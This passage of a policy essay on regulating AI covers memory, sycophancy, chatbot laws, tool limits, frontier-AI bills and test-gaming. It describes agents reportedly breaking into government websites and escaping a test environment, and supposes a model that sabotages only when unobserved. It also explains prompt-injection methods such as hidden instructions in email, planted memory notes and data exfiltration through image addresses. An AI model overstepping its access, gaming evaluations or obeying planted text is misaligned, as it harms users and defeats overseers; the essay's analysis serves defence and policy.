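A note can also do harm when nobody has tampered with it. Language models tend to agree with their users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislators, cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. That study concerned sycophancy in general, which leaves open whether memory makes it worse.

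Remembering facts about a user usually makes a model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested models with real users' conversations and found that profiles of remembered facts were associated with more unwarranted agreement. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it was bad at building profiles. Information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either. These exceptions suggest that training can reduce the problem without removing the memory.

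*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models. The researchers generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then measured how far a model's later answers departed from the correct one. Models were more sycophantic with a memory system than when they were simply given the old conversations, and the step that extracts notes from a conversation added substantially to the sycophancy.

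This is probably because extraction drops the context. Suppose the customer insists that fares are always lowest on Tuesdays, and the assistant replies that there is little evidence for this. The full conversation contains both statements, but the saved note might be just "books on Tuesdays, when fares are lowest". In the next session, the assistant may then advise her to wait until Tuesday.

It is also possible that any personal material makes a model more agreeable, whether or not it describes the right person. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these effects, using invented users whose profiles match or don't match the person asking. If mismatched profiles were just as harmful as matched ones, making notes more accurate would not help much.

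### When one conversation goes on too long

Some harms build up within a single session, where the context window is the only memory involved. Many safeguards score each message separately, so a person who becomes a little more desperate with every message may never trigger an alarm. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes this pattern in mental health chats, where the danger comes from gradually growing dependence rather than one obvious violation. The researchers built simulated patients to test whether a model keeps to its limits over many rounds.

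*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested such safeguards on a set of conversations in which risk accumulates. Systems that judged one message at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.60, on the same scale as the probes, and had to flag at least 67% of the harmless sessions to catch 90% of the harmful ones. A system that tracked risk across the whole session scored 0.993, with false alarms in 0.8% of sessions.

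The gap is so large partly because the researchers chose failures that single-message checks cannot detect. The test shows that such failures exist but not how common they are among real users. It also complicates the case for banning memory, because a safeguard against slow deterioration needs a memory of its own.

### Memory as a product defect

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, his parents blame deliberate design choices in the model GPT-4o. They list "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" first, followed by humanlike mannerisms, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. They seek damages and a court order requiring safeguards, arguing in part that the product's design was defective.

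Other plaintiffs made similar allegations in two lawsuits in June 2026, one over a death and the other over a user's near-death experience. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both allege that OpenAI collected intimate information about users' mental states and used it to keep them engaged.

These are allegations, and even if a court accepted all of them, it would be hard to work out how much harm came from memory and how much from the other features. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded their son's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline", and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company had information it could have used to protect him, and a ban on remembering anything would have removed some of it.

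### What the laws require

The first American laws on companion chatbots use memory to decide which products they cover. New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly by whether it retains information about earlier interactions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The law requires companies to have safety protocols and, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't require them to limit what the chatbot remembers.

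A definition like New York's gives a company a reason to remove memory from a product and argue that the law no longer applies. California's first law, SB 243, avoids this because it covers chatbots that can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and doesn't mention stored history. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that this makes it slightly broader than New York's.

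California's second law, Adam's Law, limits memory directly. Governor Newsom signed the law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold as companions.

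The law defines persistent conversational memory as a chatbot's "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations", according to the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes. For users under 18, these are the main requirements:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Default | Memory is off, and only a parent can turn it on |
| No linked parent account | Nobody can change the default |
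| Ages 16 and 17 | Users may reopen old conversations if the company doesn't use them to build lasting profiles |
| Memory on by default at 16 and 17 | Allowed only with effective controls to stop memory from weakening the safety measures |
| Time limits, unless a parent changes them | One hour per session and two hours per day |
| Users of unknown age | The company must determine their age or give everyone the protections for children |

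For the older group, the controls can include stopping the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on high-risk topics, and limiting long conversations.

For younger children, the law works much like a required MISRA guideline, with a parent in place of the technical authority. But the technical authority has to examine the reasons and the risks, while a parent may tap a button just because a child finds the chatbot annoying without its memory.

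The definition is also open to argument. It excludes information needed to protect the child, identify the user, maintain device settings or "enable user preferences". The last exception clearly covers a preference for short answers. It arguably also covers a note that a girl prefers to talk about her parents' divorce late at night, which is the kind of detail the Raines complain about. The June draft in the committee's analysis had a broader definition that covered any use of "information or analysis" from earlier conversations.

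### What forgetting would cost

Memory is useful mainly because it lets an agent continue work that doesn't fit in one session. Suppose a company asks an agent to check 900 hotel contracts for hidden fees, but the agent's context window only has room for 60. Without notes, the agent can't tell which contracts it has checked or compare the first with the last. It can do both if it keeps a file with one line per contract.

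Notes also reduce the computation needed. If the travel customer has had 200 conversations of 3,000 tokens each, a model given all of them has to process 600,000 tokens before it can answer. Forty notes of 25 tokens each come to 1,000 tokens.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve notes freely, but that this also gives attackers more ways to plant false notes. Existing defences against hostile instructions in web pages and documents only partly protect against such attacks. A rule requiring agents to save less would therefore make them less useful, even if it worked as intended.

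### Rules short of a ban

A regulator could allow memory but limit how a system uses it. The rules below would have different effects on the planted note about Site X and on flattery that comes from accurate notes.

| Rule | Effect on the planted note | Effect on flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Almost none | Could make it worse |
| Expiry date | Stops it eventually | Limits the build-up |
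| User can read and delete notes | Works if she notices it | Small |
| Separate stores for each user | Keeps it from reaching other customers | None |
| Record of where each note came from | Can stop the assistant from acting on it | Small |

A size limit is the nearest equivalent to fixed allocation in C, where reserving a buffer in advance keeps a program from running out of memory. But it doesn't address the danger in an assistant's notes, which comes from their content rather than the amount of data. The note "Customer wants all hotels booked through Site X without comparing prices." takes up 73 bytes, so even the 1,280 bytes of the car controller's message queue would hold 17 copies.

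A tight limit could do harm. If the scaffold discards the oldest notes when the file is full, an attacker can plant many trivial notes to push out an important one, such as "allergic to nuts". The assistant would also have to compress conversations more heavily when extracting notes from them, and *Recalling Too Well* found that the extraction step increases sycophancy.

Deleting notes after a set time limits how long a false one can do damage. California's June draft would have put children's chatbots in an "ephemeral mode" by default, with conversations permanently deleted within 48 hours. Under that rule, the planted note would have been gone before the customer asked about Porto. But an assistant that tidies its file after every session may copy an old note into a new one and restart the 48-hour limit, so each copy would have to keep the original note's date.

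Deletion can also destroy evidence. The final version of Adam's Law requires companies to keep records, for at least three years, of some conversations that indicate serious self-harm. A law can limit memory and still preserve evidence if it restricts what the scaffold may paste back into a conversation, instead of what the company may store. The final definition of memory does this, although stored conversations can still leak.

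Letting users read and delete the notes a system keeps about them takes little effort and respects their privacy, but few people will regularly check a list of forty facts about themselves. Those who do may not notice a false preference that sounds reasonable. Deletion also has to cover any summaries the system has made from the note.

Separate memory stores matter most when a firm has many customers. If the travel assistant keeps one shared file of tips for 50,000 people, one hostile web page can redirect all their bookings. With separate files, the page can affect only the customers whose assistants read it. The scaffold can enforce this separation with ordinary access permissions, but the rule also has to cover standing instructions that apply to every customer, if the assistant can edit them.

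Labelling each note with its source is the most promising defence against planted notes. The scaffold can do this because it already receives the customer's messages and the contents of web pages separately. A rule could then forbid the assistant to spend money based on a note from a web page unless the customer confirms it. The scaffold should add the label itself, because a model tricked into saving a false note might also label it as the customer's words. If a note combines several sources, it should get the label of the least trustworthy one.

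Such labels would help little with the Tuesday fares, because the customer did say that. A rule against flattery has to limit the kinds of things a note may contain. It could let the assistant save her seat preference but not her opinions about how airlines set prices.

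## Limits on the tools an AI agent can use

An assistant with no memory can still empty a customer's bank account if it has a payment tool. Limits on tools restrict what an agent can do, and they are easier to check than most limits on AI because the scaffold runs every tool and an inspector can read the scaffold's code. But one very general tool can replace all the tools a rule bans.

### Fixed and open-ended tools

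A fixed tool does one job and accepts only inputs of a stated kind, or type. An open-ended tool accepts almost anything. A shop might give its assistant one of each:

```
look_up_order(order_number: whole number from 1 to 99999999)
run_command(command: any text)
```

The order tool accepts nearly 100 million inputs, but it always returns either the details of one order or an error. An engineer can learn everything the tool does by reading its code. The other tool passes text to a command line, which might list files, delete them, or run a program the assistant has just written, depending entirely on what the assistant types.

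If a travel firm removed its assistant's other tools but kept the command line, the assistant could replace most of them:

| Tool the firm removes | A command that does the same job |
|---|---|
| Look up a booking | `grep "Lisbon" bookings.csv` |
| Save a note | `echo "aisle seat" >> notes.txt` |
| Send an email | `mail -s "Refund" hotel < letter.txt` |
| Compare fares | `python3 fares.py`, a program the assistant writes first |

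A browser is almost as general as a command line. Through web pages, an agent can send email, edit spreadsheets, make payments and use sites that run code for their visitors. A rule that banned command lines but allowed browsers would therefore achieve little. Holzmann's ban on function pointers has a related purpose, since they too make it harder to tell from the code what a program will do.

An open-ended tool isn't always more dangerous than a fixed one. A command line on an isolated computer that holds only a copy of one spreadsheet can do little worse than ruin the copy, while a payment tool with fixed fields for account and amount can do far more damage with valid inputs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential might let an agent into a system without settling "which specific actions are authorized". The travel firm could give its assistant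 a card number but have the scaffold refuse any payment above £500.

Some tools also look fixed but aren't. A database tool might have a single field called "query", but if that field accepts any database command, the assistant can read or delete every table. A workable definition might be that a tool is fixed only if each input is a number within a range, a choice from a list, or text that is never run as a command. A program could check the ranges and lists, but someone would have to read the tool's code to find out what happens to the text.

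### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. One example was the hidden text on a hotel's web page that planted a false note in the travel assistant's memory, but many injections take effect immediately.

Prompt injection attacks work because the software around the model combines the user's request, the standing instructions and any documents into one text. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who explains that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" and that models can't reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from.

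Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor to a website could type part of a database command into a form, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from other text. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

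A customer might ask her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message could contain instructions in white text to find her passport scan, send it to a certain address and delete the message. If the assistant complied, she would receive a normal summary and have no reason to suspect anything.

The security company PromptArmor demonstrated a similar attack on Antigravity, a Google tool for programmers, in 2025. According to Willison, the company hid instructions in tiny type in an online guide. These instructions could manipulate Google's Gemini model into collecting passwords and code from the user's workspace and sending them out through a browser.

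### Banning a combination

The passport theft needs access to the customer's files, an email from a stranger, and a way to send the files out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns users against any system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could steal the data.

Such a rule is still a construct ban, because it applies whether or not anyone attacks the agent. But it restricts developers less than banning any of the three outright, since they can choose which one to give up. Coding standards rarely offer that choice. MISRA C, for example, forbids malloc and recursion separately, so a program that uses only one of them still breaks the standard.

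Meta turned the idea into a design rule a few months later, in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* lists the properties, of which an agent may have no more than two in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

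"Changing state" includes actions such as deleting a file or making a booking, so the rule covers more than theft. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta intended the rule to be temporary, applying only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", as quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

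### An email assistant under the Rule of Two

Meta's example is an assistant, Email-Bot, which reads new messages from various senders (A), looks through the existing inbox for context (B) and sends replies (C). It has all three properties, so its developer must remove one or add supervision.

| Properties kept | What the owner gives up | What the assistant can still do | What can still go wrong |
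|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Automatic sending | Summarise all mail and draft replies | The owner sends a manipulated draft without reading it |
| A and C | Access to private mail | Answer enquiries at a public address | A stranger's message makes it send false or abusive replies |
| B and C | Mail from strangers | Search colleagues' messages and reply to them | A colleague forwards a stranger's message, instructions included |

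Each version takes more work than switching off one function. To remove the assistant's ability to send data, the developer also has to block less obvious routes. If a summary can display images from the web, an attacker's instructions might have the assistant put the text of a private email into an image's address. The owner's computer would then send that text to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image.

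An email assistant is safer with a separate address that receives only public enquiries. Hiding old mail is not enough to cut off its access to private data, because new mail can be private too. For example, an attacker could request a password reset code from the user's bank, then ask the assistant to forward it.

An email assistant that is supposed to avoid strangers' messages can't be allowed to search the whole archive, because the archive contains many of them. The scaffold has to filter both old and new mail by sender.

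The assistant can keep all three properties if its owner supervises it. This is like a MISRA deviation, except that the owner has to approve an exception for every reply. Checking 40 replies a day at 30 seconds each would take 20 minutes, which may be as long as writing short replies herself. She may soon start approving them without reading them.

Applying the limit to one session at a time is another weakness, because a note planted in one session can carry a stranger's instructions into a later session that handles no outside mail. The scaffold would have to treat such notes as untrusted input.

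An inspector can check compliance with the rule by marking each tool with the letters that apply. An order lookup might get only B. A browser logged in to its owner's accounts gets all three alone, because it reads strangers' pages, opens private files and submits forms. So although the Rule of Two doesn't mention browsers, it forbids the most useful kind unless someone supervises it.

Meta's diagram, as Conffab describes it, labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". That label is too strong. An agent with A and C has no secrets to leak, but a hostile web page could still make it book 30 hotel rooms.

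### Designs that keep strangers' text out of decisions

Developers can also structure an agent so that untrusted text can inform its answer but can't determine its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). The designs share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

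In one arrangement, the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything from outside. If the travel assistant were asked to send Thursday's hotel details to a customer's manager, it would commit to opening the hotel's page and then emailing the manager. Hidden text on the page could put false details in the email, but it couldn't add a payment or change the recipient.

Another arrangement divides the reading among copies of the model that have no tools. An agent checking 900 hotel contracts for hidden fees could give each contract to a separate copy, which may answer only "yes" or "no". Hostile instructions in a contract could then falsify only the answer for that contract. But the agent could not quote an unusual clause, because any free text a copy returned might contain the instructions.

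CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), allows more flexible work. It uses two models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts facts such as a date or an address from untrusted text.
3. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

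If the customer asks the agent to send her itinerary to the address in her manager's latest email, the planning model never receives that email. The reading model extracts the address, and the interpreter labels it as coming from the manager's message. A rule might then allow the agent to send the itinerary to that address but block it from sending a passport scan there. These labels are like a record of where each stored note came from, but they cover every value the agent handles.

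Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that includes injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an agent with no defence completed 84%. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks, which is a modest loss for an assistant that handles money.

The proof shows only that untrusted text can't change the program or send data where the rules forbid. The rules could still be wrong, or a summary false. If a hotel's page falsely says there is a lift, the customer will be told the same. The tasks were also short compared with a day of programming, in which an agent often can't plan its next step until it has read the result of the last one.

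Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both agents and their defences rely on current language models. They suggest asking instead which useful agents developers can build within tight limits. That seems the right question for a booking assistant, but it is less helpful to a company that wants one agent to do whatever its staff ask.

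### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue against building the most general agents. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tool to call, and higher still, whether to continue for another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance.

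Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows with each increase in an agent's control. A model that invents a fact can mislead a reader, though the reader may notice the error. If the model can also act on the invented fact, it may delete a file or send a payment before anyone reads its output. They see few benefits at the highest level of control that would justify this risk, and they favour agents that leave some decisions to people.

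One objection to such limits is that much useful work needs open-ended action. A programming agent has to run the code it writes to find out whether it works, and each program is new, so no list of approved commands could cover them all. Asking a person to approve every command also defeats the purpose of using an agent. If an agent ran 600 commands a day and each approval took ten seconds, the approvals would take an hour and forty minutes.

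Companies are already selling open-ended agents. Willison reports that Anthropic has made "auto mode", which spares users from approving each action, the default in its programming agent Claude Code for most of its subscription plans. In July 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, which he calls "very powerful" and extraordinarily confusing. These products are good evidence that people want such agents, but much weaker evidence that the agents are safe.

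The two positions are closer than they look, because Mitchell and colleagues object to code that runs without limits. A programming agent confined to one folder on an isolated computer can run any code and still be unable to reach a bank. This protection works only if the agent can't escape. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had first hacked their way out of their test environment, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*.

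### The Medicare breach

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time.

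OpenAI later told the Australian government that the model had run commands on the server through the site's public reports page, without logging in. The model listed files, read parts of the site's internal programs and settings, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or deleted anything.

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the technique was "not super-sophisticated".

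Neither combination rule would clearly have stopped the agent. It read web pages from strangers (A) and sent requests to outside servers (C), but none of these accounts mentions OpenAI giving it access to private data or sensitive systems (B). If it had no such access, the Rule of Two allowed it to work unsupervised. It gained B only by breaking in, too late for the rule to prevent the breach. Willison's trifecta has the same gap, because both rules assume that the danger comes from an attacker who hijacks the agent, and no account of the breach mentions planted instructions. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, describes an agent that tried different techniques to get the information it was seeking.

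These accounts leave out details needed to judge whether a ban on command lines would have helped, including which tools the agent had. If the attack needed a specially built request, the agent may have written code to send it, and a ban on running code might have stopped the attack. But the instructions went through a public interface, so an agent with only a browser might have been able to type them into a form.

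| Tool rule | Would it have prevented the breach? |
|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta or Rule of Two | Probably not |
| No command line or other way to run code | Unknown |
| Only approved websites | Only if the Medicare site was not on the list |
| Only downloads, no forms | Unknown, since a web address can also carry instructions |
| Only saved copies of web pages | Yes, if the agent could not reach the live web |
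| A fixed tool for each site, with choices from a list | Yes, if the agent had no other access |

A list of approved websites would not have kept the agent away from Medicare's public statistics, because a sensible person would have approved that site for the task. The two rules in the table that would have worked also take the most work. Saved pages go out of date, and many statistics sites produce their tables only when a visitor asks for them. Engineers could write a fixed tool for the Medicare site that offered a menu of years and services, but they would need another for every other source the agent might use. That is a lot of work for a single research project, though a company that sends thousands of agents to the same few sites could spread the cost.

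OpenAI instead added monitoring so that staff can immediately stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). This keeps the web available for training, but staff can act only after the agent has started to misbehave, which may be too late to prevent something as quick as creating a test file on someone else's server.

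The monitoring addresses a failure that no limit on tools would have fixed. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI did not learn of the June breach until August and told the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without that email.

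Australia's response so far also leaves the choice of tools to developers. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists among them considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines, and options for a new "failure to prevent" offence. If that offence became law, a company could still give its agents any tools it liked, but might be prosecuted for what they did with them.

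## Rules that judge frontier AI by results

The main laws on frontier AI now in force, in the European Union and California, mostly require companies to assess risks, write down their plans and report accidents. They do not limit memory, tools or unreadable reasoning, and few of their provisions require a particular result. Bills now before Congress would go further by letting officials set safety standards that a model has to meet.

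### What the law requires now

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. It requires developers to evaluate these models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. It sets no pass mark for the evaluations.

A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, listing four dangers that developers must address: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each company writes its own safety framework and decides how much of each risk to accept. The code isn't binding, but the European Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to it, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

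California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The duty to follow the framework avoids the flaw in the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which required firms to write plans but not to carry them out. But a developer can make this duty easy to meet by promising little in its framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed in New York and Illinois that are also based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

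### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override them.

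Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check companies' work. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a group that promotes such checks. He supports Trahan's bill because he thinks fixed rules would soon be out of date. He wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

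The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Its sponsors released an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Act's Republican sponsor, thinks companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

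The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these powers would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

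The laws and the SAFE draft combine process rules, outcome rules and input rules. Input rules limit or count what goes into a product, such as computing power.

| Provision | Where it appears | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety framework | SB 53, EU code | Process |
| Evaluate models and reduce risks | EU AI Act | Process, since there is no common pass mark |
| Report incidents that cause certain harms | EU AI Act, SB 53 | Process, with an outcome as the trigger |
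| Meet government safety standards | SAFE draft | Outcome, if the standards set test results |
| Pay for harm to third parties | SAFE draft | Outcome |
| Limit the growth of capabilities | SAFE draft | Outcome |
| Limit the inputs to development | SAFE draft | Input |
| Count the computing power used in training | EU AI Act, SB 53 | Input, used to decide which models the duties cover |

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

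The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Before training an ordinary transformer, engineers can estimate the figure by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but only about an eighth of California's.

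Both laws use training compute as a proxy for capability, rather than treating a large amount of it as harmful in itself. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the amount is easy to check. Under the EU Act, a developer may argue that a model above the threshold lacks the capabilities that would make it a systemic risk, and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as one.

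Computing power becomes a worse proxy as engineers find more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train this year could be matched next year with 6 × 10^25. SB 53 wouldn't cover the new model, although it could do just as much harm. LawAI notes that public information doesn't show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was above California's threshold. The group recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

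### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 of the AI Act contains outright bans, but they apply to practices rather than design features. For example, it forbids companies to use AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A firm could legally use a camera and a neural network to detect that a lorry driver was falling asleep, but could not use the same network to score how cheerful its call-centre staff were. An inspector could not tell from the network alone whether its use was legal.

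Other parts of Article 5 restrict social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases. None of these restrictions depends on whether the system is a transformer, has persistent memory or keeps learning while in use.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer's post on LessWrong, criticises Article 5 as a model for a ban on dangerous AI. Article 5 applies only when a company sells, deploys or uses a prohibited system, so the company can still build one. The penalties are mainly fines, which a rich company may treat as a business cost. These weaknesses are tolerable for a mood detector, which has no effect until someone installs it, but less so for a model that could escape during testing.

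### Why leave the design open?

A rule about results can still apply when the architecture changes. Suppose a law in 2023 had capped the number of layers in a transformer to limit hidden reasoning. A company could have complied without limiting hidden reasoning by running the same layers several times. A rule that limited how often a model could evade its monitors would have applied to both designs.

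*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from farming. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and can also produce crops with commercially useful traits. The paper suggests that these crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. Plant breeders had used radiation long before the law, but the law gave companies a reason to prefer it.

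Leaving the design open also allows safer methods that nobody foresaw. A law against all dynamic memory allocation would have forbidden it in Rust programs too, even though Rust's compiler prevents many of the worst memory errors. DO-178C avoided this problem by requiring evidence from aircraft companies instead of forbidding the technique.

Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus on how people use AI and the results. They would allow technology-specific rules only if technology-neutral ones are impractical, the benefits outweigh the harm, and the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. They accept that catastrophic risks may justify such rules.

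### Volkswagen and the law of the test

American exhaust rules allowed new diesel cars to emit only a small amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, but let each maker decide how to meet the limit. Engineers checked compliance by running a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds.

Volkswagen wrote software to recognise emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used information such as the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

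Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit, depending on the car and route. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied, so the limit was achievable.

A construct ban was already in place and did not prevent this. American rules prohibited "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. The ban did little good until road measurements gave inspectors a reason to look for the software. It then made Volkswagen's conduct much harder to excuse.

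Truck makers had done something similar in the 1990s. Seven manufacturers settled with the US government in 1998 over engine software that saved fuel but raised emissions during steady motorway driving, which the official test hardly covered. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) uses this history to argue that performance rules give companies a reason to design for the test. Companies get approval based on a laboratory result, even though the legal limit is on pollution.

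### New Zealand's leaky buildings

The problem with New Zealand's building code was that nobody could measure the result in time. The Building Act 1991 introduced the code, which set out how buildings should perform and left builders more freedom over methods. Outer walls had to give adequate protection against moisture, and the main structure normally had to last at least 50 years.

During the 1990s, many builders fixed smooth cladding directly to the frames of houses, leaving no gap for water to drain. Roofs often had little or no overhang to keep rain off the walls. By the end of the decade, builders were also using timber that hadn't been treated against rot. Water that got behind the cladding couldn't dry out, and the frames decayed.

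A new wall could show no damage, so to apply the code, a council inspector had to predict how it would perform years later, often with little evidence about new materials. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

The performance-based code was one of several causes. Some builders did poor work, and official guidance accepted untreated timber. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2003) puts much of the blame on weak accountability, because the new system gave builders and certifiers more discretion without making them answer adequately for the results. New Zealand kept the code but made its guidance more specific. The standard way to comply came to include treated timber and, on riskier walls, a drained cavity, which an inspector can see as soon as it is built.

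The two cases help identify the conditions that an outcome-based rule needs. Someone must be able to measure the result before the damage is done, under conditions that resemble ordinary use. Neither case shows that outcome-based rules usually fail. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese found that the reasons for preferring them are largely theoretical, because few researchers have measured how well they work. The evidence for coding standards is also thin, so a lawmaker can't choose between the two approaches by comparing their average records.

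### When the model recognises the test

A frontier model can recognize a test, as Volkswagen's software did, without anyone having programmed it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to tell test material from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

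A model's ability to recognise tests makes the results misleading only if it behaves differently when it does so. Suppose a model sabotages one in 10 tasks that it takes to be real, never sabotages a task that it recognises as a test, and recognises 95% of tests. Testers would see sabotage in only 0.5% of tests, compared with 10% of real tasks. In 100 tests, they would have about a 60% chance of seeing none.

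Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by copying tasks from actual use. This is harder for the most serious dangers, because testers cannot safely give a model a real chance to release a virus, and a simulated laboratory may contain clues that it isn't real.

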